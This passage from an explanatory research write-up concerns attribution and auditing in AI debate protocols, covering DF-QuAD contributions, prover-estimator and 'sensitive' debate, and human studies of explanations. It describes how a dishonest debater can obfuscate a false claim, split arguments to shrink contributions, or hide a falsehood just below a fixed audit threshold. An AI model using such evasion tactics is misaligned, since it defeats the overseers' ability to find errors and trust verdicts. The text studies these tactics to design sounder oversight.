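The labels can also mislead. Because a contribution of 0 counts as "proponent", two redundant full-strength attackers under DF-QuAD would both be labelled proponents if contributions were measured by removing one argument at a time. Shapley values would label them correctly. Čyras and colleagues acknowledge that the tree depends on the choice of contribution function. They left tests with users to future work and also planned versions for decision thresholds and for comparing several topics.

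### Which subclaims to check

The best reason to use attribution is that it helps judges choose what to check when they can't check everything. A judge who can ask an expert about only three of ten subclaims should not waste a question on one that could not change the verdict. Attribution can also show that a verdict depends on one weak point, such as an overrated attack, when a reader might otherwise assume that a long debate had produced a well-supported result.

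The ranking measures how much each subclaim influenced the verdict, not whether it is true, so it should not be the only basis for choosing what to check. A subclaim that everyone accepts may contribute most, while a doubtful one in third place may be more worth checking. A reasonable rule is to check subclaims that are both influential and uncertain, and to recompute the verdict with each one corrected.

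Debaters can also influence the ranking by how they divide their arguments. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 0.9 lowers a topic from 0.5 to 0.05, so its removal contribution is −0.45. Splitting it into five attackers of strength 0.37 leaves the verdict at 0.05 but reduces each one's contribution to −0.03.

Research on debate protocols deals with a more extreme version of this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater who claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one subclaim must be false. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which neither debater can do in practice.

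Their protocol does not require the opponent to find the false subclaim. The opponent gives each subclaim a probability, and the first debater has to show where those probabilities are wrong. An honest debater can win if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being changed,

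$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

This must hold for every $\varepsilon$, even if the changes tend to occur together. The paper's definition was corrected in July 2026 because an earlier version made the main theorem wrong.

Suppose a debater claims that most studies of a drug show it works. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, $\rho$ is 4. If the conclusion instead depends on ten separate steps all being correct, $\rho$ is 10, because any one error overturns it. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

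*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this condition into a rule for checking. The opponent calculates $\rho$ from the way the first debater has divided the claim. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose the first debater claims that 66 of 99 studies favour a drug. If it is false that most of the studies favour it, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly counted, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 favourable studies, a single error could overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

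Neither paper discusses attribution, but their results have consequences for it. With 66 favourable studies, reversing any one of them leaves the majority in place, so no single study decided the outcome. A stable argument may therefore have no decisive subclaim for an auditor to find. A conclusion that depends on only one subclaim is also stable, with $\rho=1$, because the judge knows what to check. Arguments are difficult when many subclaims could each overturn the conclusion. An auditor who finds one decisive subclaim should therefore keep looking, because the number of decisive subclaims matters more than finding one.

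A dishonest debater who knows a fixed rule such as "check the three largest contributions" can also evade it by putting the false statement in the subclaim with the fourth-largest contribution. Li and colleagues prove that, however an auditor distributes the checks, some set of subclaims that could overturn the conclusion receives at most $1/\rho$ of them. Choosing subclaims at random according to Li and colleagues' weights guarantees every such set at least that share. Those weights are a better guide than a ranking by contribution when the debater might be dishonest.

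Even with good weights, checking a debate with several levels takes a lot of work. Three levels with 99 subclaims per claim produce 970,299 final subclaims. If $\rho$ is 4 at every level, one run of the protocol catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64. Li and colleagues prove that, if $\rho$ is at least 4 at every level, no method that learns about subclaims only by asking the judge can succeed with far fewer than 64 questions. Attribution cannot avoid this limit, because it shows where an error would matter but doesn't locate the error.

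These theorems concern conclusions that are either true or false. For graded verdicts, a rough substitute is to add up the sizes of the gradients. On Mill Street under DF-QuAD, the sizes for *b* and *c* add up to 0.5, so errors of 0.1 in both should move the verdict by about 0.05. The actual verdict is 0.125. Lowering both to 0.4 changes it to 0.18, and raising both to 0.6 changes it to 0.08. The substitute works only for small errors and provides none of the protocol's guarantees.

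### Whether people would understand the result

No published study appears to have tested whether contribution scores help people judge a debate or audit a verdict. The nearest experiment tested argument graphs. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic gave 96 participants arguments as text, either alone or with a graph. Those who saw the graph followed the formal principles more closely. A larger follow-up, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, only partly replicated this, and the benefit did not extend to newly added principles. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, so auditors may need some training before a dispute tree helps them.

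Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that people may like an explanation without learning much from it. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarized an AI judge's behaviour as a set of rules. Users found the rules significantly more useful than a simpler method, but understood the judge only marginally better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), which measured accuracy, people who read a model's arguments for both possible answers did no better overall, but were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong.

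A trial of attributions should therefore measure how often people catch wrong verdicts, not how satisfied they are. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides a suitable design. Its participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could not verify the answer, and the researchers controlled how often the AI was right, because misplaced trust is hard to observe when a system is nearly always correct. For debates, one group could see only the transcript and verdict, another could also see the contributions, and a control group could see the same contributions assigned to the wrong subclaims. If the control group caught as many wrong verdicts as the group shown the correct assignments, the contributions would not be adding useful information.
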